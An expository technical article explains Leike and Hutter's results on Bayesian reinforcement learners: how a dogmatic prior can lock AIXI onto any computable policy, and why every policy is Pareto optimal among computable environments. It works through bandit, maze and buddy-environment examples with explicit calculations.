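# Dogmatic priors and the triviality of Pareto optimality for Bayesian reinforcement learners

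## Bayesian agents, environment classes and universal priors

A Bayesian reinforcement learner does not know which world it is acting in. It starts with a prior, which is a weight for every world it considers possible, and picks the actions that bring the most reward on average under those weights. The reward is a number it receives after each action. The agent updates the weights as it gains experience. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the prior can continue to matter greatly for an agent that acts, even where its influence fades with experience for one that only predicts.

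Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button has always given a reward of 0.5, and the agent has never pressed the right one. The agent's prior puts a weight of 0.6 on a world in which pressing the right button ends all reward forever, and 0.4 on a world in which pressing it gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The expected reward per step is 0.4 for pressing right and 0.5 for pressing left, so the agent presses left. It will keep pressing left, because the left button gives 0.5 in both worlds and so provides no evidence about the right one. If the second world is the real one, the agent forgoes half of the available reward forever, even though its calculations are correct.

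This result depends largely on the bad outcome being permanent. A patient agent would press the right button once if it could then go back, because it would lose 0.5 reward once in the bad world and gain 0.5 at every later step in the good one.

### Histories, policies and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

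Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and commonly also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes neither assumption. The next percept may depend on an action taken a million steps ago, and the environment may contain traps, which are regions of low reward that the agent cannot leave. Leike does assume that the true environment, written μ, belongs to a known countable class. He considers this a weak assumption when the class is as large as that of all computable environments.

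An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the agent discounts them. A discount function gives each time step t a non-negative weight γ(t), and the weights have a finite sum. Γ(t) is the total weight from step t onwards. The effective horizon is the smallest k for which Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) ≤ ε, which means that at most a small share ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next k steps. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. If the weights fall as 1/t², the horizon with the same ε is roughly 99t, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. The horizon limits how long an agent has to benefit from what it learns by exploring.

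The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the remaining weight:

V(π, ν, h) = E[ γ(t)r(t) + γ(t+1)r(t+1) + … | h ] / Γ(t)

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. In the literature, a state that gives reward 1 forever is called heaven and has value 1, and a state that gives reward 0 forever is called hell and has value 0. In the two-button example, always pressing left has value 0.5 in both worlds, while pressing right leads to heaven in one and hell in the other.

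### The mixture and the Bayes-optimal policy

An agent that does not know μ needs something to plan with in its place. A Bayesian agent uses the mixture, written ξ, which is the average of all environments in the class, weighted by the prior w. The probability of a series of percepts under ξ, given the agent's actions, is the sum over all ν of w(ν) times the probability of those percepts under ν. After a history h, each environment has a posterior weight

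w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) and ξ(h) stand for the probability of the percepts in h, given the actions in h.

For example, suppose a button gives a random reward of either 1 or 0. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.3 in environment B. The prior weight is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The agent presses the button and receives 1. Under the mixture, this reward had probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the posterior weight of A is 0.225/0.45 = 0.5. A second reward of 1 raises the weight of A to 0.75.

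The same formula leaves the weights unchanged for the agent that keeps pressing left in the opening case. Both worlds assign probability 1 to what the agent saw, so the ratio ν(h)/ξ(h) is 1 for each of them, and the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4 after a million presses.

A Bayes-optimal policy is one that has the highest value in the mixture after every history. Its value there is an average over environments:

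V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

For the right button this gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal policy presses left and has value 0.5. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, a gap of 0.2. Hutter proved in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that this gap can never be negative, meaning that the best value in a mixture is at most the average of the best values in its members.

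A Bayes-optimal agent does explore. Its calculation includes what it would learn from an action and how it would use that knowledge later, so it tries new things whenever the expected gain makes up for the reward it gives up. As Leike points out, however, it does not explore completely in a general class of environments.

### AIXI and the universal prior

This leaves open which class to use and which prior to put on it. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed a class containing roughly every environment that a computer program can generate, and a prior that favours the simple ones.

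To measure simplicity he used a universal Turing machine (UTM), which can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on that machine, and the environment receives a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). Each further bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. In a second formulation, which is equivalent though not always numerically equal, one runs a program of random coin flips on the machine and takes the probability that it produces the percepts in question.

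A universal prior is any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in this class. There are infinitely many universal priors. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior. No computer can run AIXI because K is incomputable, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

The class also has to contain semimeasures, which are environments whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that these are needed because some programs stop producing output and no algorithm can tell which programs compute true probability measures. One can interpret the missing probability as the agent's death or as ignorance, and the 2015 results do not depend on which interpretation is used.

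### Why the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction

The choice of UTM determines which environments count as simple, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The definition of AIXI does not specify a machine. For a long time the choice seemed minor, for reasons that come from the theory of prediction.

Ray Solomonoff developed the passive counterpart of AIXI in the 1960s. His predictor uses a universal mixture to forecast the next symbol of a sequence it cannot influence. Suppose the sequence is binary and the shortest program that generates it has K bits. Each time a prediction is wrong, the mixture has assigned the actual symbol a probability of at most one half. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for the successive symbols, so n errors reduce it to 2^(−n) or less. But that probability is at least 2^(−K),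 the weight of the shortest program, so the predictor makes at most K errors, even over an infinite sequence.

Changing the UTM changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence, because any UTM can run the programs of any other with an interpreter of fixed length. This is the invariance theorem. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the error bound rises by at most 1,000, and after that the new predictor is as good as the old one. Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length, therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes.

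The constant can still be very large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) stresses that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence, and Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Even with a terrible machine, though, a predictor eventually recovers, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. It therefore keeps receiving evidence against a bad prior, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

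### What an agent learns about its own policy

There is a positive result for agents too, known as on-policy convergence. Let the agent follow a policy π in the true environment μ, and let the prior give μ some positive weight. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows. In words, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the truth. The reason resembles the argument for prediction. The mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so the evidence can never rule the truth out, and along the histories that π produces the forecasts of ξ and μ merge. Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains a weaker version, with convergence on average, and Leike proved the form given here.

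On-policy convergence covers only the policy that the agent follows. Another policy may have a higher value in μ, but if the agent's estimate of that value is too low, the agent does not follow the policy and does not discover the error. The agent with two buttons is an extreme case. Its estimate for the left button is exactly right from the first step, but its estimate for the right button is 0.4 when the true value is 1. On-policy convergence does not guarantee that this error will be corrected.

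### Why universal optimality seemed a fair expectation

When Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he gave "strong arguments" that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Two years later he proved that a Bayes-optimal policy for any class of environments is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. No other policy has a higher average value when environments are weighted by the prior.

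A policy is self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as its lifetime grows. Hutter's third theorem, which concerns learning, proves that if a class admits any self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too. This applies, for example, to Markov decision processes in which the agent always returns to every state, though with discounting it requires an effective horizon that grows without limit.

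In a later overview of the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter stated the general expectation explicitly: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He meant that no other program could solve or learn problems in significantly fewer interaction cycles. He argued largely by analogy. The mixture converges to the true environment, an agent that knows the true environment acts optimally, and in prediction the same substitution of ξ for μ worsens performance very little. He wrote that AIXI depends "(slightly)" on the choice of machine, which was a reasonable view given the invariance theorem.

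Hutter also saw limits to the analogy. The overview gives an example of two environments in which the first action leads to heaven or to hell, and the action that saves the agent in one ruins it in the other. No policy can do well in both, so no policy is self-optimising for a class that contains such a pair, and the class of all computable environments does. Hutter also noted that it is not enough for ξ to converge to μ along the actions taken, because the agent's choice of action also depends on its forecasts for the alternatives. He concluded from the first difficulty only that AIXI cannot be blamed for failing at what no agent can do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still describes AIXI as a universally optimal rational agent.

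The narrower claim that holds without qualification, as Genewein and colleagues state it, is that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI need not achieve the highest reward in each one. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, and so on the universal Turing machine used to define it.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold chosen in advance. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that always takes the same action.

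## How a dogmatic prior keeps an agent on one policy

The agent with two buttons never pressed the right one because its prior gave a weight of 0.6 to a world in which doing so ends all reward. Leike and Hutter turned this situation into a general recipe. Their theorem starts from a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a threshold ε above 0, all of which anyone may choose freely. They then construct a second universal mixture, written ξ′. Take any history h in which the agent has so far acted as π prescribes. If

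V(π, ξ, h) > ε

then the next action of π is the only optimal action for an agent that plans with ξ′.

The prior behind ξ′ is called dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to π as if to an ideology. The policy π can be a bad one. Leike's lecture slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) give the example of a policy that does nothing at every step. With the matching prior, AIXI also does nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to yield more than ε.

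### Building the mixture

The construction begins with a single environment, ν. While the agent's actions match π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. At the first action that differs from π, ν returns a reward of 0, and the reward stays 0 at every later step even if the agent goes back to π.

A universal prior covers ν only if a program can generate ν. Such a program runs ξ, computes the action π would take at each step, and switches to zeros the first time the agent's action differs. This requires π to be computable. The program must also be able to approximate ξ's probabilities from below, which it can do if it can approximate the prior weights from below.

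The second step is to mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

ξ′ is still a universal mixture, because an environment with weight w in ξ has weight at least εw/2 in ξ′. The two coefficients may add up to less than 1, since only their ratio affects what the agent does. With ε = 0.01, ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ.

### Why experience leaves the belief in hell unchanged

As long as the agent follows π, the percepts it receives are exactly as probable under ν as under ξ. Hence ν(h) = ξ(h), and the mixture gives the history a probability of

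ξ′(h) = ½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h) = ξ(h) × (1 + ε)/2

The posterior weight of ν is its prior weight times ν(h)/ξ′(h), which comes to

w(ν | h) = ½ × 2/(1 + ε) = 1/(1 + ε)

The formula no longer contains the history, so the weight of ν is the same after a million steps as at the start. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), stays on ξ.

While the agent follows π, its predictions of the results improve just as they would if it planned with ξ alone, and on-policy convergence still holds. But ν and ξ differ only in what they predict after a departure from π, so a history with no departures gives the agent no evidence for one over the other.

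It remains to compare the options. If the agent takes the next action of π and continues with π, both components of the mixture predict the same value, V(π, ξ, h), which is above ε by assumption. If it takes any other action, ν pays 0 forever and ξ can offer at most 1, the highest value there is. Departing is therefore worth at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. The agent strictly prefers to stay with π, and this completes the proof. The bound covers every plan that begins with a departure, including a plan to try something once and use what it reveals. However useful the information might be, it cannot raise the value in ξ above 1.

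### A bandit with two arms

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses which of several arms to pull, each with its own payout. Suppose one of two arms is safe and pays 0.3 every time. The other pays 0.9, but the agent doesn't know that. Let π be the policy of always pulling the safe arm, and let ε be 0.01.

The agent's belief in hell is then 1/1.01, or 0.990, and stays there. The agent expects switching to be worth at most 0.01/1.01, or 0.0099, while the safe arm is worth 0.3. It therefore keeps choosing the safe arm and forgoes 0.6 at every step, two thirds of the reward it could have had.

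The original mixture may be perfectly sensible. Suppose that ξ has no doubts about the safe arm and gives equal weight to two possibilities for the other one, a payout of 0.9 and a payout of 0.1. With geometric discounting at 0.99 per step, an agent that plans with ξ tries the other arm at once. In the bad case it loses 0.2 for one step and goes back, so trying has a value of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.599

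which is about twice the value of staying. Under ξ′ the same plan is worth 0.0099 × 0.599, or 0.0059.

In this bandit, a far milder prior would have the same effect. If the agent assigns hell a probability of one half, trying the other arm is worth 0.2995, still slightly less than 0.3. The theorem uses an extreme weight to keep the agent on policies worth much less than 0.3.

The agent keeps believing in hell only because it never chooses to pull the other arm. If someone forced it to pull that arm once, it would receive a reward of 0.9. This is impossible under ν after a departure, so the posterior weight of ν would fall to 0 and the agent would plan with ξ from then on.

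### What happens below the threshold

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for the agent to keep following π, so the agent may still follow π after V(π, ξ, h) has dropped to ε. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI leaves π only when it expects very little reward from it, since it then has little to lose. Whether it then leaves depends on the value of other policies under ξ.

The threshold is an upper limit on the estimated value at which the agent leaves the policy. In the proof's comparison, the value of a departure is ε/(1 + ε) times the best value that ξ expects after it. In the bandit with the two possible payouts, this was 0.0059. If the safe arm began to pay less, the agent would stay at least until its estimate for that arm had fallen to 0.0059, which is below the threshold of 0.01. If ξ expected only 0.1 from the alternative, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.001.

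The threshold also applies to an estimate, V(π, ξ, h), which early on can be far from the reward π actually receives. A policy that does well in the true environment may fall below the threshold because ξ initially underestimates its value. Another policy may receive no reward for a long time and stay above the threshold because its expected later reward under ξ is high enough.

### When the agent stays forever

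Leike and Hutter say informally that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards are bounded away from zero. The formal condition is on the agent's value estimate, so this claim also requires showing that good actual rewards keep the estimate high. The argument below is an inference from the theorem, not part of it.

Let μ be the true environment and w(μ) its weight in ξ. Suppose first that μ is deterministic and that the value of π in μ is at least c at every step, where c is some number above 0. The true environment gives the agent's history a probability of 1, and ξ gives it a probability of at most 1. The posterior weight of μ in ξ, which is w(μ) × μ(h)/ξ(h), therefore never falls below w(μ). The value of π in ξ is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments, none of which is negative, so the contribution of μ alone sets a floor:

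V(π, ξ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ, h) ≥ w(μ) × c

If ε is smaller than w(μ) × c, the condition of the theorem holds after every history the agent meets, so the agent follows π forever.

Suppose that the shortest program for the bandit above has 20 bits and that ξ gives it a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. With c = 0.3, a threshold of ε = 2 × 10^(−7) is small enough to keep the agent on the policy. This threshold is very cautious because it works even if every other environment not yet ruled out gives no reward. On-policy convergence guarantees that the estimate eventually approaches the true value, so for any ε below c the agent can leave the policy only during an early period, but nobody can say in advance how long that period will last.

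The weights in a universal prior come arbitrarily close to 0, so this argument does not give a single ε that works in every environment. A designer who wants the agent to stay with π forever needs some idea of how complex the true environment is and how well π does in it.

If μ is stochastic, a run of bad luck may push the posterior weight of μ below w(μ), and then the floor no longer holds. The posterior weight of μ is w(μ) divided by ξ(h)/μ(h), so this ratio measures how far the weight has fallen. Leike includes a proof that a ratio of this kind is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its present value when the data come from the distribution in the denominator. If some of the probability in ξ is missing, the expected next value is at most the present one, which is enough here. The ratio starts at 1 and is never negative.

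Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies to such quantities. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A gambler who plays fair games and never borrows has, by the same result, at most one chance in a hundred of ever owning a hundred times the initial stake. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of μ stays above δ × w(μ) at all times. A threshold of

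ε = δ × w(μ) × c

then keeps the agent on π forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that the value of π in μ is at least c after every history that can occur.

To see how tight this bound is, suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Let ξ assign weight one half to this arm and one half to a dead arm that never gives a reward. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.3, the formula gives δ = 0.01/(0.5 × 0.3), so the probability of failure is at most 0.067. We can also calculate the exact probability. The first reward rules out the dead arm, so the estimated value can fall below the threshold ε only during an initial run of zeros. The estimate is 0.0116 after nine zeros and 0.0082 after ten, which is below the threshold. Ten zeros in a row have probability 0.7^10, or 0.028. With ε = 0.001 it takes sixteen zeros, which have probability 0.0033, and the bound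 is 0.0067. In both cases the bound is about twice the exact probability, and an agent whose estimate has fallen below the threshold will not necessarily leave the safe arm.

### Reweighting environment by environment

The proof so far treats the mixture ξ as if it were one more environment that ν can copy. This works for the class of all semicomputable environments, because that class contains its own universal mixtures. Many smaller classes do not contain their own mixtures, and Leike adapted the proof in his thesis to work without this property.

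He gives every environment in the class a twin, which behaves identically while the agent follows π and pays 0 forever after a departure. Each environment keeps a share ε of its original weight and passes the rest to its twin. If ρ is the mixture of all the twins under the original weights, then

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

Staying with π is again worth V(π, ξ, h), which is more than ε, and departing is worth at most ε.

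In the stochastic arm example, the agent can learn whether the arm is live or dead under this prior, but not whether it is in the original environment or its twin. With ε = 0.01, the live and dead arms each start with a weight of 0.005, and their twins each start with 0.495. If the agent pulls the arm and receives a reward, the dead arm and its twin drop to 0, while the live arm rises to 0.01 and its twin to 0.99. The odds between the live arm and its twin are still 1 to 99, because nothing that happens under π can distinguish the two.

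The construction works only if the class contains the twins. In a plain bandit, an arm's reward does not depend on the agent's earlier actions, so no plain bandit can punish one pull forever. An agent whose prior covers only plain bandits may expect little reward from an untried arm, but it cannot believe that pulling it will ruin the safe arm as well. Trying the arm therefore sacrifices one step's reward, which a sufficiently patient agent will accept. AIXI can believe that one pull will ruin the safe arm, even when it faces a plain bandit, because its class contains every computable way the world might react to it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Bayesian agents in general are vulnerable if the environments they consider are reactive and the designer may reweight them at will. They make an exception for decision processes in which every mistake is reversible and the effective horizon grows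 without limit.

### Imitating any policy

If a policy earns almost nothing, its value can fall below the threshold, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will follow it. Leike and Hutter prove a corollary that partly closes this gap. For any computable policy π and any ε above 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value at the start differs from π's by less than ε in every environment. This holds even in environments that no program can generate and in those where π earns nothing.

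Because later rewards are discounted, two policies that agree over the effective horizon, which is 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, have values within 0.01 of each other in any environment. Keeping the agent on π for that long requires a threshold that π's value stays above throughout those steps. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories up to this length. After each of them, π's value V(π, ξ, h) is positive, because ξ always gives some weight to an environment that is consistent with the history and gives some reward afterwards. The smallest of these values is therefore also positive, and any positive threshold below it will do.

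Such a threshold may be extremely small. Even with only two possible percepts, it must work for 2^459 different percept sequences, and after some of them the expected value of π under ξ will be close to zero. The corollary guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't indicate its size.

The guarantee also concerns the value measured from the first step. An agent that imitates π for 459 steps and then does something else still counts as a near-perfect imitation, because the later steps add little to the discounted sum. The original theorem is more useful to someone who cares about what the agent does at step 10,000, as long as π keeps getting enough reward.

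If the discount weights are 0 after some step m, so that the agent has a finite lifetime, the same argument covers its whole life. For every deterministic policy, there is then a universal prior under which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones after every history it can produce up to step m. The policy does not have to be computable, since a finite table can store everything it does in m steps. So however foolishly a deterministic agent behaves throughout its life, its behaviour is optimal under some universal prior.

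The finite-lifetime corollary uses a different prior for each policy. Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior, the indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. For two actions, 0 and 1, they define a universal machine that reads m extra bits before it runs a program, and reverses the agent's action at step t if the t-th extra bit is 1. These bits are random under the prior, so the program is equally likely to receive any series of actions whatever the agent does, and the agent's choices do not affect the percepts it expects. All its options tie, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. A dogmatic prior produces no ties along the chosen policy, so it determines the behaviour completely.

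### Prediction, loops and short horizons

AIXI can fail under a dogmatic prior even at tasks where its actions do no lasting harm. Leike and Hutter consider sequence prediction, where the agent guesses the next bit and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, which is above any small threshold. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half.

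Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many errors on the same sequence. AIXI may predict the next bit just as confidently, since both learn from the sequence as it appears. But AIXI puts most of its weight on an environment in which a correct guess at the wrong moment ends all reward, so it never makes such a guess.

The exception is an agent with a constant horizon of 1, which considers only the next reward. It does succeed at sequence prediction, a result that goes back to Hutter's 2005 book. Leike and Hutter explain that no threat of hell can influence an agent this short-sighted.

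An agent with a horizon of 1 stops following π when π is about to guess wrong and the agent is practically certain of the correct bit. With ε = 0.01, the correct guess has an expected immediate reward of about 0.0099, because ξ, under which the guess is rewarded, still has that much weight. A far-sighted agent keeps following π, which is worth about 1/3 to it because of the correct guesses π will make later. For the agent with a horizon of 1, following π is worth almost nothing at this moment, so it makes the correct guess, receives a reward of 1 and thereby refutes ν.

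A horizon of 1 does not free the agent from the dogmatic prior in every task. In the bandit, the safe arm gives an immediate reward of 0.3. The other arm has an expected immediate reward of at most 0.0099, because in ν the rewards are zero from the first action that departs from π. An agent with a horizon of 1 therefore also stays on the safe arm. In sequence prediction, it departs from π because π sometimes yields no reward, whereas the safe arm always gives 0.3.

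A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI in any loop of a Markov decision process that yields some expected reward, or on any arm of a bandit that does. For example, a ten-step loop might give a reward of 0.5 on the last step and nothing on the others, while a constant reward of 1 is available elsewhere. The loop's value is lowest just after the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that lowest value is 0.048, so an agent that estimates it correctly stays above a threshold of 0.01 throughout the loop. With a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest value is about 0.0005, and the agent may well leave then. The more patient agent is easier to trap because it still gives weight to the next reward when it is nine steps away.

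### A simulated agent that stays in its corner

In *AIXIjs*, a master's thesis with accompanying software, Aslanides (2016) tested a dogmatic prior on a simplified version of AIXI. The agent moves through a maze on a grid. In the standard set-up, the grid is ten squares by ten and the agent starts in a corner. One square dispenses a reward of 100 with probability 0.75, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Because an exact calculation would take too long, the agent plans by sampling 600 possible futures up to six steps ahead. Runs typically last 200 steps, and Aslanides averages the results over 50 runs.

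For the dogmatic version, Aslanides gave the agent a prior that assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps. A trap gives a reward of -5 per step forever, and waiting in the corner gives -1 per step. The real grid contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the entire run and never received a positive reward. An agent that has found the dispenser can average a reward of 75 per step by staying there.

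These rewards also determine how strong the prior has to be. No square gives a reward of more than 100 per step. If the agent assigns probability p to a trap, it expects leaving the corner to yield at most −5p + 100(1 − p) per step, which is less than −1 once p exceeds 101/105, or about 0.962. Above that threshold, the agent will stay in the corner whatever it expects to find in the rest of the maze.

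A run of 200 steps cannot prove that the agent will stay in its corner forever, but the length hardly matters here, because waiting there reveals nothing about the neighbouring squares and the agent faces the same decision at every step. The crude planning method does not explain why the agent stayed, because with the same kind of planner and a uniform prior over the position of the dispenser, the agent left its corner and in some runs found the dispenser early. Aslanides chose the prior to produce this result, so the simulation is best seen as an illustration of the theorem whose arithmetic one can check by hand.

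The 2017 conference paper that followed, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, does not repeat the test. It uses a uniform prior for all its agents and cites the 2015 theorem for the effect of bad priors. One of its examples shows a milder failure that involves no threat of hell. In a 20-by-20 maze, the agent explored much of the grid, settled at a mediocre dispenser in the lower half and never found a more rewarding one near the top.

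## Why every policy is Pareto optimal in a rich class of environments

The agent that stays on its safe arm forgoes two thirds of the reward it could have had, yet it is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's 2002 theorem shows that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, even if its prior is dogmatic. Leike and Hutter's second 2015 result shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, which explains how an agent that performs this badly can meet the standard.

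Write V(π, ν) for the value of a policy π in an environment ν, measured from the first step. Another policy σ dominates π in a class of environments if

V(σ, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν in the class, and V(σ, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one.

A policy is Pareto optimal in the class if no other policy dominates it. Economists apply the same idea to people instead of environments, calling a distribution of goods Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing.

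### A class with two environments

Suppose an agent can press a left button, press a right button or wait. In environment L, the left button pays 1 at every press and the right one pays 0. In environment R it is the other way round. Waiting pays 0 in both and changes nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a few policies have these values:

| Policy | Value in L | Value in R |
|---|---|---|
| Try left, switch to right after a 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
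| Try right, switch to left after a 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always press left | 1 | 0 |
| Wait one step, then try left | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies are Pareto optimal, since each does as well as possible in one environment and loses only one step in the other. Trying left dominates the remaining three. Waiting wastes a step in this class, because a policy that skips the wait collects the same rewards one step earlier. Pareto optimality therefore rules out some bad behaviour here without using a prior.

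### Hutter's theorem

Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any class, provided that the prior gives every environment in it a positive weight. The proof takes a few lines. Let π be Bayes-optimal and suppose that σ dominates it. Multiply each environment's value by its weight and add up:

Σ w(ν) V(σ, ν) > Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

The inequality is strict because σ does better in at least one environment, that environment has a positive weight, and σ does no worse in any other. The left side is the value of σ in the mixture ξ, and the right side is the value of π in ξ. But no policy has a higher value in ξ than π, so σ cannot exist.

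With equal weights on L and R, trying left has an average value of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for always pressing left and 0.855 for waiting first. The condition on the weights is needed because, if the prior gives L a weight of 1 and R a weight of 0, always pressing left has the highest possible value in the mixture even though trying left dominates it.

The theorem places no other condition on the class, so it applies to AIXI. Hutter called Pareto optimality only a "necessary condition" for an agent that aims to be optimal, and in the same paper he added balanced Pareto optimality, a stricter, weighted version.

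### The buddy environment

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all semicomputable environments. Pareto optimality is therefore not a useful necessary condition in such a class, because it rules out no policies. Even the policy that does nothing is Pareto optimal, and so is a policy designed to collect as little reward as possible.

To prove this for a deterministic policy π, suppose another policy σ does better than π in some environment. It is enough to find an environment in the class where σ does worse than π.

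Since the two policies earn different rewards somewhere, they must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Let h′ be the shortest such history, breaking ties alphabetically. If h′ is k − 1 steps long, the policies differ at step k. Some discount weight must remain at that step, as it always does under geometric discounting. For an agent with a finite lifetime, one instead chooses a history after which the difference in actions affected the rewards in the environment where σ did better.

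Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" μ for π. It replays the percepts of h′ for the first k − 1 steps. If the agent then takes the action that π takes after h′, μ gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gives a reward of 0 forever.

Both policies act as in h′ up to step k, so they collect the same rewards until then. From step k onwards, π receives the highest possible reward and σ the lowest. Hence

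V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = Γ(k)/Γ(1)

which is above 0. The rival loses in μ, so it does not dominate π, and the proof is complete.

For example, let π be the policy of always pressing left, and let σ press left twice and switch to right if both presses pay 0. With only L and R in the class, σ dominates π, because both have value 1 in L, but in R σ has value 0.81 and π has 0. The policies first differ after two left presses that each paid 0, so k = 3. The buddy environment pays 0 for the first two steps, then pays 1 forever only if the third press is also left. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step has 0.1 of the total weight, the second 0.09, and all later steps together 0.81. In this environment, π has value 0.81 and σ has 0, so the normalised loss is 0.81.

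A rival policy that stops pressing left only at step 4 does not lose in that environment, because it presses left at step 3 and then receives 1 forever, whatever it does. It does lose 0.729 in another buddy environment, which pays only after a fourth left press. Proving that always pressing left is Pareto optimal therefore requires a buddy environment for every step at which a rival might switch.

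The later a rival policy first differs from π, the smaller its loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 0.0057 if they first differ at step 50. The proof still holds, because a policy that dominates π cannot do even slightly worse than π in any environment. If the definition were relaxed to ignore losses below, say, 0.01, only rivals that agree with π for the first 44 steps could dominate it, so a policy that starts badly would still not be dominated by any rival that starts well.

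### Why the buddy is computable when the policy is not

The dogmatic prior requires a computable policy, because its central environment has to check every action the agent takes against π. A buddy environment makes only one such check, so its program only has to store a list of k − 1 percepts and the single action that π takes after h′. If there are two actions, there are two candidate programs, one that rewards the left button and one that rewards the right. One of them is the buddy. Both are computable, so the class contains the buddy even if nobody can find out which program it is.

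For a computable deterministic policy π, the single environment ν from the dogmatic prior can replace all the buddies. Like the mixture it copies, ν gives every finite series of percepts positive probability as long as the agent follows π. Any rival policy that departs from π therefore does so with positive probability in ν, and gets less value than π as a result. This shortcut does not cover AIXI, which is incomputable, but the argument with buddies does.

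Some buddy environments are contrived, since storing a long and irregular history takes a long program. But the buddies that protect the always-left policy are simple. Their programs only have to count to n and check one press, and a number such as 1,000 takes ten binary digits. Tasks that give no reward until someone has persisted for a fixed time are not strange either. Even contrived environments count, because the definition of Pareto optimality treats all environments alike. Giving them less importance would require weights, which amount to a prior.

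### Policies that choose at random

The 2015 proof covers deterministic policies. Leike's thesis extends the theorem to stochastic policies and needs only the class of computable environments whose probabilities add up to 1. He takes a history h′ after which π chooses some action a with higher probability than σ does, and makes the buddy environment reward a.

His environment replays the percepts of h′ whatever the agent does before step k. His formula for the difference counts only the path through h′, but random policies can reach step k along other paths. Suppose that both policies choose the first button by tossing a coin, and that π then presses the same button again while σ presses the other one. Let h′ be the history in which the first press was on the left, and let the buddy reward a left press at step 2. Then π reaches heaven by pressing left twice, and σ reaches it by pressing right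 and then left. Each does so with probability one half, so the environment does not separate them.

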